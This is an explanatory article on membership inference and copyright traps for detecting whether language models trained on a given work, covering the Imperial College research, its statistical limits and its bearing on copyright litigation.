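# Matthieu Meeus on training-data transparency: copyright traps and membership inference in court and regulation

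## Testing whether a published work was used for training

Companies train large language models to predict the next word in very large collections of text, including books, news articles and academic papers still under copyright. Many of these companies disclose little about what they collected. Igor Shilov of Imperial College London pointed out to Brogan and Ralton, in the university news report *Hidden data could reveal if an AI model was trained on copyrighted material*, that the composition of the training data is public for GPT-3 and Meta's first LLaMA model but not for GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. He added that developers "have little incentive to be open about their training procedure". An author who suspects that a company used her novel therefore has to look for traces in the finished model. Researchers use the term membership inference for inferring from a model's behaviour whether a given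 text was in its training data.

Matthieu Meeus, a coauthor of Shilov's, joined Imperial's Computational Privacy Group as a PhD student in October 2022, after a master's degree at Harvard and a job as a data scientist at McKinsey, according to the group's page *Matthieu Meeus*. The page still listed him as a PhD student in August 2026, and Ntumba (2026) had also described him as one that January in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*. In 2024, he gave Brogan and Ralton his reason for the group's work: if creators are to receive fair compensation, "transparency in AI is paramount".

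### What the tests measure

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, give an example from *The Brothers Karamazov*. They fed a passage to OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA, up to the words "there are vague", and the model gave the next word, "rumors", a probability of 0.088. The loss for a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, here about 2.43, so a token that the model predicts well has a low loss. For a text of N tokens the loss is the average:

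loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of this loss, and it measures how poorly the model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model predicted the text as well, on average, as if it had been choosing each token from ten equally likely options.

Training lowers a model's loss on its training data, so a text in that data (a member) should tend to have a lower perplexity than a comparable text that was not (a non-member). Suppose a developer trained a model on novels A and B but not on C and D, and the perplexities are 8 for A, 14 for B, 12 for C and 20 for D. The member has the lower perplexity in three of the four possible pairs of a member and a non-member. The AUC, which is the chance that a test scores a random member above a random non-member, is therefore 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A yes-or-no answer also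 requires a threshold. If the test labels every text with a perplexity below 13 a member, it correctly identifies A, misses B and wrongly labels C a member. The false positive rate, which is the share of non-members wrongly labelled members, is then one half.

All of these figures depend on knowing from the start that A and B were members and C and D were not. Without this knowledge, called the ground truth, nobody can set the threshold sensibly or count the errors. Raw perplexity is also a poor guide, because B may be a difficult book and C may be full of stock phrases.

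### The document-level method

Most earlier tests judged passages of a few hundred tokens at most. A copyright owner usually wants an answer about a complete work, so Meeus, Jain and colleagues took on document-level membership inference, which tests whether a whole book, article or paper was in a model's training data. They chose OpenLLaMA because its training data are public, so they could check their labels.

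Meeus and his colleagues collected texts that were likely to have been used for training ("members") from two sources that most developers use. They took books that Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library of mostly public-domain works, had put online by February 2019, and papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to February 2023. For non-members, they took books and papers added to the same sites later. Old and new books can differ in style, so they kept only books first published between 1850 and 1910 to give the two groups similar publication dates. They drew 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each source.

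They then ran every document through the model in windows of 128, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and recorded the probability the model gave each actual token. Anyone can do this with a model that is free to download, and processing the books took them about a day. They assumed a base model, one not yet tuned to follow instructions or chat, so the results may not apply to a commercial chatbot.

Any model predicts "the" more easily than "rumors", whether or not the passage was in its training data. To correct for this they normalised each probability by the rarity of the token. Their best formula was

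(1 − (p_max − p)) / f

where p is the probability of the actual token, p_max is the highest probability that the model gave to any token at that point, and f is the token's frequency in the collected documents. In the Dostoyevsky passage the top-ranked token was the word piece "susp", at 0.183, so the numerator for "rumors" is 1 − (0.183 − 0.088) = 0.905.

Books in their sample averaged about 112,000 tokens, each yielding one such value. The researchers took the negative logarithm of each value, sorted the results into 1,000 bins, and described each document by a histogram showing the share in each bin. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the histograms of 1,600 documents with known labels and tested it on the other 400. They did this five times, holding out different documents each time.

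The classifier's AUC was 0.86 for books and 0.68 for papers. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found about 19% of the member books and 6% of the member papers. Older passage-level tests, scaled up to the same documents, reached AUCs of at most 0.56 for books and 0.57 for papers. The results were strikingly high for a model trained on such a large corpus, and the paper concluded that accurate document-level membership inference was possible, but these numbers are now of historical interest.

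### A word count that did better

Meeus and several of the same coauthors undermined the result in *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), a survey paper that appeared at the security conference SaTML in 2025. They built a classifier that works without querying a language model. It uses a random forest to predict membership from the word counts of a text.

Such a classifier can do better than chance only if members and non-members differ in something besides membership, in which case it may do very well. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every training text begins with "The quick, brown fox jumps". A test that looks only for that phrase will be almost perfect, even if the model retained nothing. Statisticians call this kind of difference between the two groups a distribution shift.

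On the Gutenberg books, the word counter reached an AUC of 0.997. After Meeus, Shilov and colleagues cut the first and last 10% of every book, it still scored 0.889, higher than the 0.856 the original method had reached by querying the model. They found the same problem in other collections, including WikiMIA (excerpts from Wikipedia articles about events) and BookMIA (excerpts from copyrighted books), both of which another team had released in 2023.

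| Texts | AUC from word counts alone | AUC reported for a test using the model | Words that helped separate the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gutenberg books, complete | 0.997 | 0.856 | gutenberg, ebook, online |
| Gutenberg books, ends removed | 0.889 | none reported | colored, mediæval |
| arXiv papers | 0.690 | 0.678 | 2007, 2010, prove |
| WikiMIA | 0.988 to 0.994 | 0.74 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
| BookMIA | 0.937 | 0.88 | didn, wasn, upon |

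The last column explains most of it. Articles about events contain dates, and an article that mentions 2023 cannot have been in a dataset that closed in 2022. Papers cite recent work, so the years in their citations show roughly when they were written. The Gutenberg books had a less obvious flaw. Volunteers add standard text at the start and end of each file, such as a note on who transcribed it, and the wording changed over the years. With the ends removed, the classifier could still use spelling and vocabulary, because the books that went online later contained less old-fashioned typography and fewer racial slurs, even though their original publication dates matched those of the earlier group.

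The normalisation formula suggests how vocabulary could have affected a test of memorisation. It divides a number between 0 and 1 by the token's frequency, which can change the value by a factor of thousands, so a book's histogram largely reflects how rare its words are. With the same histogram and 128-token windows, the AUC for books was 0.57 without normalisation and 0.86 with it. The score also stayed flat across OpenLLaMA models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, whereas earlier research had found that larger models memorise more. Neither paper demonstrated this explanation, which is inferred from the formula and the scores.

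Meeus, Shilov and colleagues credit Duan and colleagues with first flagging the time gap, and Das and colleagues published a very similar word-count check in the same week as their own. By then, at least ten newer tests had reported results on collections with the same defect. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* now includes a footnote acknowledging that its high scores may reflect a distribution shift rather than memorisation. The critique means that an AUC of 0.86 is no evidence that OpenLLaMA retained anything from the Gutenberg books, though it does not prove that the model retained nothing.

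### Comparisons without the age gap

A fair test needs members and non-members that differ only in membership, and the cleanest way to get them is to split the data at random. The creators of the Pile, a public collection of English text, set aside a random part of it, and the developers of the Pythia models trained them on the rest. On this split the word counter fell to between 0.48 and 0.55, depending on the type of text, which is about what random guessing would score. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues applied their own document-level method to 1,000 arXiv papers from each side of the split. Four variants scored between 0.485 and 0.548. The best of the passage-level tests that they scaled up to whole papers reached 0.554.

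Most developers don't publish such a split. For their models, Meeus and his colleagues adapted regression discontinuity design, a method from economics that compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. OpenLLaMA's training data included arXiv papers up to the end of February 2023, so they used papers from February as members and papers from March as non-members, since academic prose hardly changes in a month. The word counter's score dropped from 0.69 to 0.534.

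This experiment nearly repeats the 2023 one on papers, using the same method and model but shortening each paper to 5,000 words. The AUC fell from 0.68 to between 0.508 and 0.522, with a margin of error wide enough to include 0.5.

The authors acknowledge practical limits to the cutoff comparison. It requires knowing when the developer stopped collecting data, which may be well before the model's release, and having many similar texts from before and after that date. Researchers post more than 10,000 papers on arXiv every month, and newspapers publish articles in similar numbers, but the approach could be difficult for something like crime novels. A score of 0.5 from a word counter is only partly reassuring, because a more sophisticated classifier might find differences that the word counter misses.

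Even in a random split, members and non-members can be hard to tell apart because much of the text on the web is repeated. In the Pile, the non-member Wikipedia articles shared on average about a third of their seven-word sequences with the training data, so the model had in effect trained on parts of them. Discarding the non-members with the most overlap leaves an unusual set. After one strict filter, the word counter could separate member from non-member GitHub code with an AUC of 0.86. Overlap also affects tests on books. If reviewers and fans have quoted a novel widely online, a model may predict its best-known lines even if the book itself was never in the training data. An author who has not yet published can avoid much of this problem by planting a copyright trap, which is a unique generated text. She can later test whether a model trained on the trap by comparing it with other texts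 generated in the same way.

### Much stronger tests

Scores near chance might only mean that the tests were weak. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), which Meeus coauthored, addressed this possibility with a test called LiRA (likelihood ratio attack). LiRA takes a great deal of computation because the tester trains many reference models, some with the text in question and some without it, and records each model's loss on the text. The tester then measures the loss of the model under investigation on the same text and computes how much more probable that loss is under the distribution from models trained with the text than under the distribution from models trained without it. Because all the losses are on the same text, its age and difficulty can't distort the result.

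The team trained more than 4,000 models of up to about one billion parameters on web text. Under normal practice, with a standard ratio of data to model size and a single pass through the data, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model of 85 million parameters, 0.689 at 302 million, 0.547 at 489 million and 0.553 at roughly one billion, with no steady trend. Repeating the data raised the AUC. A model of 44 million parameters went from 0.620 to 0.744 when the team trained it twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, and a larger model reached 0.797 after ten passes. Longer texts and texts that came late in training were easier to detect.

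For someone testing a single book, the consistency of individual results may matter more than the averages. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same data, changing only the random seed that set the order of the texts, and checked whether LiRA classified each text the same way every time. The overall AUC was stable at about 0.75 (this high because the training set was unusually small), but the individual classifications varied. At a false positive rate of 2%, the decisions on about 18% of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. The test might correctly classify such a text as a member only because of the order in which the developer happened to feed in the data.

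These experiments used short web texts and models far smaller than current commercial ones, so they do not show what is possible for a complete book. But an outsider could not run LiRA on a commercial model, because it requires training dozens of similar models on similar data. Hayes and colleagues regard their scores as an upper bound on what tests that need less computation could achieve in the same setting.

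In 2026, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark that relies on developers shuffling their data before training. They took a Pythia model partway through training, treated the texts it had already processed as members and those still to come as non-members, and confirmed that they could not distinguish the two groups by word counts (AUC 0.505). Six published tests, run on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, scored between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly better than chance.

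Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, found somewhat more. They tested OLMo 2, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, whose developers have published the data from every stage of training. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality, and removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. Two of the 18 tests tied for the highest average AUC, 0.68. One was Zlib, among the oldest and simplest of the tests, which divides the model's loss on a text by the text's compressed size.

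Scores varied widely around the average. Zlib scored 0.59 on texts from pre-training, the first and largest stage, and 0.78 on texts from mid-training, when developers add smaller amounts of selected material. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to the type of text, because curated mathematics problems were far easier to detect than anything else. Ordinary web prose belongs mostly to the first stage, so a novelist or a newspaper can expect a score nearer 0.59. Even 0.59 is higher than Wang and colleagues measured. Filtering out overlapping non-members probably explains part of the difference. Meeus's warning about filters applies here too, although a word counter scored only 0.50 on the filtered texts.

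Shi and colleagues also built a second version of their benchmark in which they deliberately mismatched the two groups. With the same models and tests, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42. A novelist who compares her 2015 book with novels published after a model's release unknowingly creates the same mismatch. Unless she has books like her own whose training status is known, a high score may reflect the age of the text rather than its use in training.

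## Planting a copyright trap before publication

Map makers of the early 20th century sometimes drew a street or a town that did not exist. If it turned up on a competitor's map, the competitor had copied theirs. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to text. Before publishing a work, an author inserts a generated passage, the trap, into it many times. A language model is trained on a huge number of texts and may never output the trap, so the author has to use membership inference to test whether the trap was in the training data.

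### Making and testing a trap

The author first needs a reference model, which can be any language model she can run herself. Meeus and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. They gave it an empty prompt and sampled each token from the 50 most likely candidates until the passage was 25, 50 or 100 tokens long. They varied the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, to get passages ranging from very predictable to very odd. They then measured each passage's perplexity with the same model and sorted the passages into ten bands, from 1 to 11 for the lowest up to 91 to 101 for the highest.

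The author picks one passage as her trap and inserts it at random points between the words of her text. She keeps other passages from the same generator unpublished, as controls. When a developer releases a model, she measures its loss on the trap and divides it by the reference model's loss:

ratio = loss of the target model on the passage / loss of the reference model on the passage

A low ratio suggests that the developer trained on the trap. Suppose the reference model has a perplexity of 50 on both the trap and a control, which is a loss of 3.91. If the target model has a perplexity of 40 on the trap and 55 on the control, its losses are 3.69 and 4.01, and the ratios are 0.94 and 1.02. Dividing by the reference model's loss corrects for some passages being hard for any model to predict.

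Traps avoid the mismatch that spoiled the tests on published books. A generator can produce thousands of passages that an author might equally well have used as her trap, whereas nobody can produce the novels she might equally well have written. Suppose she generates 1,000 passages and publishes one at random. If the developer did not train on it, its ratio is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000. She also knows that the other 999 were non-members, because they never left her computer. After-the-fact tests lack this ground truth. She can still favour odd passages, as long as her controls come from the same perplexity band.

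In their later survey, Meeus and colleagues tested whether word counts could separate 100-token traps from controls. The AUC was 0.543 ± 0.037, so the two groups were hard to tell apart by vocabulary. A trap can't show where the developer found the work, though, because a pirated copy would also contain the trap.

### The CroissantLLM experiment

To test the method, Meeus and colleagues joined a team that was training CroissantLLM, a French and English model with 1.3 billion parameters, from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. They expected such a small model, trained on so much text, to memorise little. To confirm this, they took 1,000 books without traps, put a random half into the training data and held out the rest. Their document-level test from 2023 scored 0.513 on these books, and Min-K% Prob, another published test, scored 0.524.

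They planted traps in another 7,500 public-domain books, one trap per book. In 6,000 of them they inserted a generated passage 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. In the other 1,500 they repeated an excerpt from the book itself 100 times. The model trained on the trapped books twice, so 1,000 insertions meant 2,000 exposures. The table gives the AUC of the ratio test on the generated traps, with each figure based on 500 traps and 500 controls.

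| Length of trap | 1 insertion | 10 insertions | 100 insertions | 1,000 insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the longest, most repeated traps gave a clear signal, with an AUC of 0.748, which means that about one in four comparisons between a trap and a control gave the wrong result. That AUC is too low for a single trap to support Brogan and Ralton's claim, in Imperial's announcement, that an owner could "confidently prove" unauthorised training.

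Short traps were slightly easier to detect when the researchers also gave the model the 100 tokens preceding the trap in the book. At 1,000 insertions, this raised the AUC from 0.557 to 0.603 for 25-token traps and from 0.627 to 0.685 for 50-token traps, but it didn't help with the longest traps. The researchers had also wondered whether the model was ignoring the traps because they were unrelated to the surrounding book. The repeated excerpts suggest otherwise, since 50 tokens of the book's own prose, repeated 100 times, had an AUC of 0.492.

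Less predictable passages made better traps. For 100-token traps inserted 1,000 times, the AUC rose from roughly 0.65 for the most predictable passages to 0.8 for the least predictable, and the correlation between perplexity band and AUC was 0.715. The researchers attribute this to surprising passages causing larger adjustments to the model during training. The most detectable traps had much higher perplexity than passages of the same length from real books, which also makes them conspicuous.

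The AUC was still rising when training ended, so more passes over the same data would probably have made the traps easier to detect. Compressing the finished model made them only somewhat harder to detect. The longest traps still had an AUC of 0.697 when the model's parameters were stored at 4 bits instead of 32.

Meeus and colleagues remeasured the same traps for their survey and got somewhat lower results, 0.704 at 1,000 insertions and 0.617 at 100. The best of 13 other tests reached 0.626. The ratio test may have an advantage because its reference model, LLaMA-2, also generated the traps. An author who plants her own trap would have the same advantage, since she knows which model she used.

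### Readers, crawlers and filters

The books in the experiment averaged about 98,000 tokens. A 100-token trap inserted 1,000 times would add 100,000 tokens of strange text, roughly doubling the length of a typical book. Meeus and colleagues accept that this may be impractical for book authors, who also can't hide the added text in a single printed book.

Instead, they recommend the method to online publishers, who can put the trap in a part of the page that browsers do not display. Brogan and Ralton gave the example of one trap repeated across all of the BBC's travel articles. A positive result would show that the developer used some of the articles, but not which ones. In the experiment, every copy of a trap was in the same book, so nobody has measured how well the method works when the copies are spread across a website. However, the developers shuffled the training data, which spread the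 copies across the whole training run.

The researchers put a trap in an invisible page element and confirmed that Apache Nutch, a web crawler also used for the public web archive Common Crawl, picked it up. This addresses only part of the objection, because after downloading a page, developers usually run a separate program to extract the main text and discard menus, footers and other clutter. That program may discard the hidden element too.

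The next obstacle is deduplication, the removal of repeated documents or passages from training data. Removing duplicate documents doesn't affect traps, because the articles around them differ, but removing duplicate passages can remove them. In 2024 Meeus and colleagues argued that most developers deduplicated by document, that searching terabytes of text for repeated passages took a lot of computation, and that aggressive deduplication could make a model worse at some tasks. They expected traps to stay useful for the foreseeable future.

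Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, tested whether two standard filters would remove repeated passages from a sample of 10 million tokens. They inserted 25 copies of a 100-token passage into existing documents. The document-level filter removed none of them, and a filter for exact repeats, run once, removed about half. The CroissantLLM results suggest that a trap repeated 1,000 times would still work after losing half its copies, though less well, but a developer could run the filter again.

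By January 2026 the inventors of the trap had become more pessimistic. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, published in *Nature Communications*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) wrote that traps of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times "would be trivially removed by commonly deployed deduplication techniques". They were referring to a technique that deletes any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once.

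The argument that finding repeated passages is too expensive has also weakened. The Imperial researchers needed about 96 hours on one machine with 96 processors to find the repeated passages in most of the Pile, while training CroissantLLM took 17 days on 240 specialised chips. Current training sets are far larger than the Pile, but a company that can afford to train on them can probably afford to search them too.

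An author cannot know in advance how her work will be deduplicated or filtered, because practice still varies. SlimPajama, a public training set of 627 billion tokens, went through document-level deduplication only, and Shilov and colleagues found more than 700,000 sequences in it that each occurred at least 1,000 times. An ordinary trap would have been one of many repeated sequences there. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained their models on a web corpus that had been both deduplicated and filtered, with a model selecting the documents.

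Meeus and colleagues found that the rule-based and perplexity filters then in use did not remove their traps. But a developer who is looking for traps has better tools, such as a simple filter built by Cui and colleagues that counts how often short sequences of tokens recur and measures how well a small language model predicts them. Identical traps stood out clearly from normal text because they recurred far more often than their wording would suggest. Meeus and colleagues had already warned in their 2024 paper that publishing the research makes it easier for "malevolent model developers" to evade detection.

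Planting a trap doesn't help with a book that is already in print. The paper *STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a related method that rewords the work instead of inserting foreign passages. The owner publishes one reworded version and keeps others private for comparison. Most authors who reviewed such rewordings found them acceptable, though rewording can introduce errors. This method must also start before publication. Its inventors consider that a fundamental limit of such statistical tests, which depend on information about how the published text was produced.

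### Fuzzy traps

The Imperial group's main way around deduplication is the fuzzy trap, whose repetitions differ by a few words. Shilov, Meeus and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, who leads the group's work on traps, proposed it in 2024. They start with a 100-token trap and make each copy by replacing a few tokens. They use a second language model to find replacements that fit the context, so the copies still read like variants of the same passage.

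Meeus and his colleagues inserted each trap ten times into a collection of books and trained an existing model of 1.3 billion parameters on it. The AUC for detecting the traps was 0.90 with ten identical copies. It fell to 0.87 when each copy had four changed tokens, to 0.84 with eight and to 0.68 with 32. A single insertion scored 0.59, so the altered copies clearly contributed. An author checking for a trap needs to test only the original wording, since averaging the scores of all ten versions brought no real improvement.

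Whether a trap survives filtering depends partly on where the changes fall. With four changes at random positions, the longest run of tokens shared by copies was about 61, long enough for a 50-token filter to catch. Spacing the changes evenly cut the longest shared run to about 41 tokens, and the AUC was still 0.86.

The score of 0.90 came from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small amount of text. Fine-tuning produces memorisation much more easily than pretraining does. Ten identical copies of a 100-token trap had scored 0.552 in CroissantLLM, so the 0.90 does not indicate what a publisher could expect from a large pretraining run. The small difference between identical and fuzzy copies is more likely to carry over to pretraining, because it persisted when the researchers changed the learning rate, which also changed the overall level of memorisation.

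For the 2026 article, Shilov and colleagues extended the experiment to four families of models, again by further training, this time on 100 books totaling 8.8 million tokens. They expressed the value of a near-copy as a fraction of an exact one, so if ten near-copies have the same effect as six exact copies, each is worth 0.6. A near-copy with ten of its 100 tokens changed was worth between 0.60 and 0.65, depending on the model, and one with half its tokens changed was still worth 0.13 to 0.19. At 0.65, an author would need about 1,540 near-copies to match 1,000 exact ones, if the fraction holds for that many copies and for pretraining, neither of which the experiment tested.

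They call this effect mosaic memory. Meeus told Ntumba that models can combine "fragments that look different but share a common core". That core is mostly shared words rather than shared meaning. When a chatbot paraphrased the whole trap, each paraphrase was worth only 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy, and paraphrases that kept more of the original wording were worth more. Word order also matters, since reversing the relative order of a tenth of the token pairs cut a copy's value to about 0.53. An author making a fuzzy trap should therefore swap a few words and leave the rest unchanged.

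Near-copies are also common in ordinary web text, which makes fuzzy traps somewhat harder to single out. For sequences that occurred 1,000 times in SlimPajama, Shilov and colleagues estimated about 4,000 more versions within 14 edits. One source was a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow a template and differ in little besides the name. Even after a simulated 50-token filter, about 2,500 near-copies of each sequence remained within 20 edits. A stricter filter would catch more of them but could remove valuable training data, as Ntumba also reported.

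Fuzzy traps are less likely to survive a deliberate search. Cui and colleagues tested their targeted filter only on identical traps, but it examines sequences as short as five tokens. Many sequences of that length still repeat across copies of a fuzzy trap with four changes per 100 tokens. The Imperial researchers concede that an informed and motivated developer could remove fuzzy traps too.

### Larger models

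CroissantLLM is small by current standards, but it appears to be the largest model in which anyone has tested these traps during pretraining. Wei and colleagues ran the closest experiment at a larger scale, training models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 and 500 billion tokens. They inserted ordinary book passages and other texts, choosing at random which to include and how often, up to 256 times. They found that memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus, and that a model could forget texts that appeared only early in training.

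Both findings are discouraging for someone planting a trap. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, five times as many as CroissantLLM, so the same 1,000 copies would make up one-fifth as large a share of the training data. Larger models tend to memorise more, which could help a trap, but no experiment has shown which effect is stronger for a trap in a current commercial model. Wei and colleagues also recommend that developers use larger corpora and place sensitive text early in training to reduce its memorisation. Following this advice would weaken traps as well. They inserted their texts into a corpus that was already deduplicated, so their experiment cannot show whether a trap would survive data cleaning.

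The ratio test needs the probability of each token, but many companies that sell access to models show customers only the generated text. Cui and colleagues designed an alternative that needs only that text. They invented a dish, the Heritage Pie, gave it a country of origin and three unlikely ingredients (pheasant, okra and papaya), and had a language model write many different documents about it. An owner can then ask a chatbot about the pie and compare its answers with randomly chosen countries and ingredients.

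They added 1,000 such documents to 100 million tokens of further training for OLMo-7B, then tuned the model to answer questions. The tuned model gave the planted details 76.5% of the time, far above chance. The documents also passed all the filters the team tried, including the targeted one. But their concentration in the training data was much higher than it would be in a real pretraining run. The owner also has to publish false statements, which the team proposes to hide from human readers in the same way as a trap.

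No publisher appears to have reported planting traps on its site and later detecting them in a commercial model. In 2024 the Imperial team, which had put its code online, told Brogan and Ralton that it intended to build a tool for generating and inserting traps.

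## Using the result in a copyright case

A detected trap, or a high membership inference score for a published book, is evidence that a developer trained on the text, but a copyright case usually involves more. A court may also have to decide whether the copying was lawful and whether the finished model contains the work or outputs it to users. Membership inference addresses only whether the company copied the work for training, so a judge could fully accept a positive result and still rule for the company.

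### What a court may have to decide

In the United States, an owner must show that she holds a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work, as the book authors suing OpenAI explain in their *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026). A company makes a copy when it downloads a book as well as when it trains on it, and a judge may treat the downloaded copy separately, as happened in Bartz v. Anthropic, a suit by authors against the maker of the Claude models. Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) quotes the court's finding that "Not every copy was even necessary nor used for training LLMs".

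Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's training on the books was lawful but let the claims over pirated copies go forward, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025). Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement that September. A membership test would have been little help with the piracy claims, because it cannot detect a book that a company downloaded but never used for training.

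In the US, whether training is lawful depends on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. The defendant has to prove fair use, and courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. A second California judge also found for the developer in June 2025, in Kadrey v. Meta, but stressed that the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, later ruled against a legal research startup, though Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges stressed it was not a generative AI case.

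The next major ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is hearing a dozen or so combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide on fair use without a trial, and by 11 November he had yet to rule (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Much of the argument is about whether large numbers of AI-written books would count as harm to the market for human ones, and membership inference has no bearing on that question. At least 44 of the 56 outside briefs commented on this theory of market harm (Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

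European courts have also considered whether a model itself contains a copy. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, in its case against OpenAI. The court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, which also appeared in its outputs. An appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the music site laut.de published *KI-Urteil* (2026). An English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion.

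No American court has yet decided whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on, according to Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*. A model's parameters store statistical relationships, and its outputs are partly random, so the same prompt may produce a protected text one time and not the next. Lemley and Cooper think the most likely result under current law is that judges will find a copy only where the work is easy to extract, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley formerly represented the defendants in Bartz and Kadrey.) If they are right, a positive membership test would not show that a model contains a work, since training can make a text slightly more predictable without making it extractable.

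The OpenAI litigation suggests how large that gap can be. The news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, and OpenAI says the publishers' own experts place 6.3 million of these in the training data, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. According to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), experts for three of the publishers used more than 250 million prompts to try to extract articles and recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' works. These are one party's figures, but they imply that most articles used for training could not readily be extracted.

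### When disclosure makes a test unnecessary

During a case, a court can order the developer to hand over its records. In Bartz, nobody had to infer from Claude's behaviour which books Anthropic had obtained. Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* describes at least five million copies downloaded from the pirate library LibGen in June 2021 and at least two million from another pirate library a year later. Most filenames in Books3, a further collection, identified the book inside, so an author could look for her title in a list.

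The book authors suing OpenAI likewise write that "Defendants do not dispute that they copied Plaintiffs' works". Their motion covers 194 works, and they trace many of the copies to LibGen. They also allege that the collections named "Books1" and "Books2" in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper were known internally as "Libgen1" and "Libgen2". A membership test might have suggested that GPT-3 was trained on a particular novel, but it could not have shown where OpenAI got its copy.

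The news publishers compare their articles directly with the defendants' copies. According to PPC Land, The New York Times and the Daily News group seek immediate judgment only on articles that pass two checks. At least 80% of the article's three-word sequences must appear in the defendants' copy, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words. This method requires access to the data but not to the model, and it gives a far clearer answer than a perplexity score.

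Membership inference could matter more before a suit begins, when an author has only the model and whatever the developer discloses voluntarily or by law. It could also matter if records are missing. The book authors allege that OpenAI deleted its LibGen files in the summer of 2022 because of legal concerns. Enough evidence survived for them to bring their motion, but another developer might leave less. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to share their communications about deleted datasets, Law360 reported.

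A search of news reports found no case in which a party offered a membership inference test or a copyright trap as evidence. Court dockets may still contain an example, since the parties redact much of their expert evidence. Plaintiffs have usually offered text extracted from the model instead, according to *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024). Some authors also pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but Zhang and colleagues observe that a model could learn to do that from a book's Wikipedia page.

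### How much a positive result adds

The value of a positive result depends on how often the test detects members, how often it wrongly flags non-members, and how likely it was before the test that the model had trained on the work. The following illustrative calculation assumes that the scores of members and non-members are normally distributed with equal variance, which may not hold for real traps.

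The best traps in CroissantLLM had an AUC of 0.748. Write Φ for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. The distance d between the average member and the average non-member, in standard deviations, is then

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.748) = 0.945

For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold must be 2.326 standard deviations above the average non-member. The share of members that score above it is

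Φ(0.945 − 2.326) = Φ(−1.381) = 0.084

The test therefore catches about 8% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members, so a positive result multiplies the odds that a work was used in training by about 8. If the author initially thought there was a 10% chance that the developer had used her book, a positive result would raise the odds from 1 to 9 to about 8.4 to 9, or a 48% chance. A negative result would lower the 10% only to about 9%, because the test misses most members.

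Several traps together work much better than one. Suppose an author plants independent traps in 25 works and the developer trained on either all of them or none. Averaging the 25 scores doesn't change the gap between members and non-members, but it cuts the random variation to a fifth. The table compares this with a single trap and with Zlib, which scored 0.59 on ordinary pre-training text in the OLMo 2 experiments.

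| Evidence | AUC of each test | Members caught at a 1% false positive rate | A prior of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zlib on one text | 0.59 | 2% | 20% |
| One trap | 0.748 | 8% | 48% |
| 25 traps in 25 works | 0.748 | 99% | 92% |

The last row is optimistic because each of the 25 traps would need 1,000 copies to match the one in the experiment, and averaging would not remove a bias that shifted all the scores in the same direction.

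### Bounding the false positive rate

The calculation assumes a 1% false positive rate, but Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary membership inference cannot establish such a rate for a commercial model. The relevant rate is how often the test would flag this particular text in models trained without it. As with LiRA, measuring that rate would require training new models, which an outsider cannot do at commercial scale.

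Testers therefore measure how often the test flags other texts that the model wasn't trained on, but a low rate can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that models predict very well half the time even without training on it, while they predict every other text they weren't trained on poorly. The test would wrongly indicate half the time that the developer had used the first text, but its false positive rate measured on the other texts would be zero.

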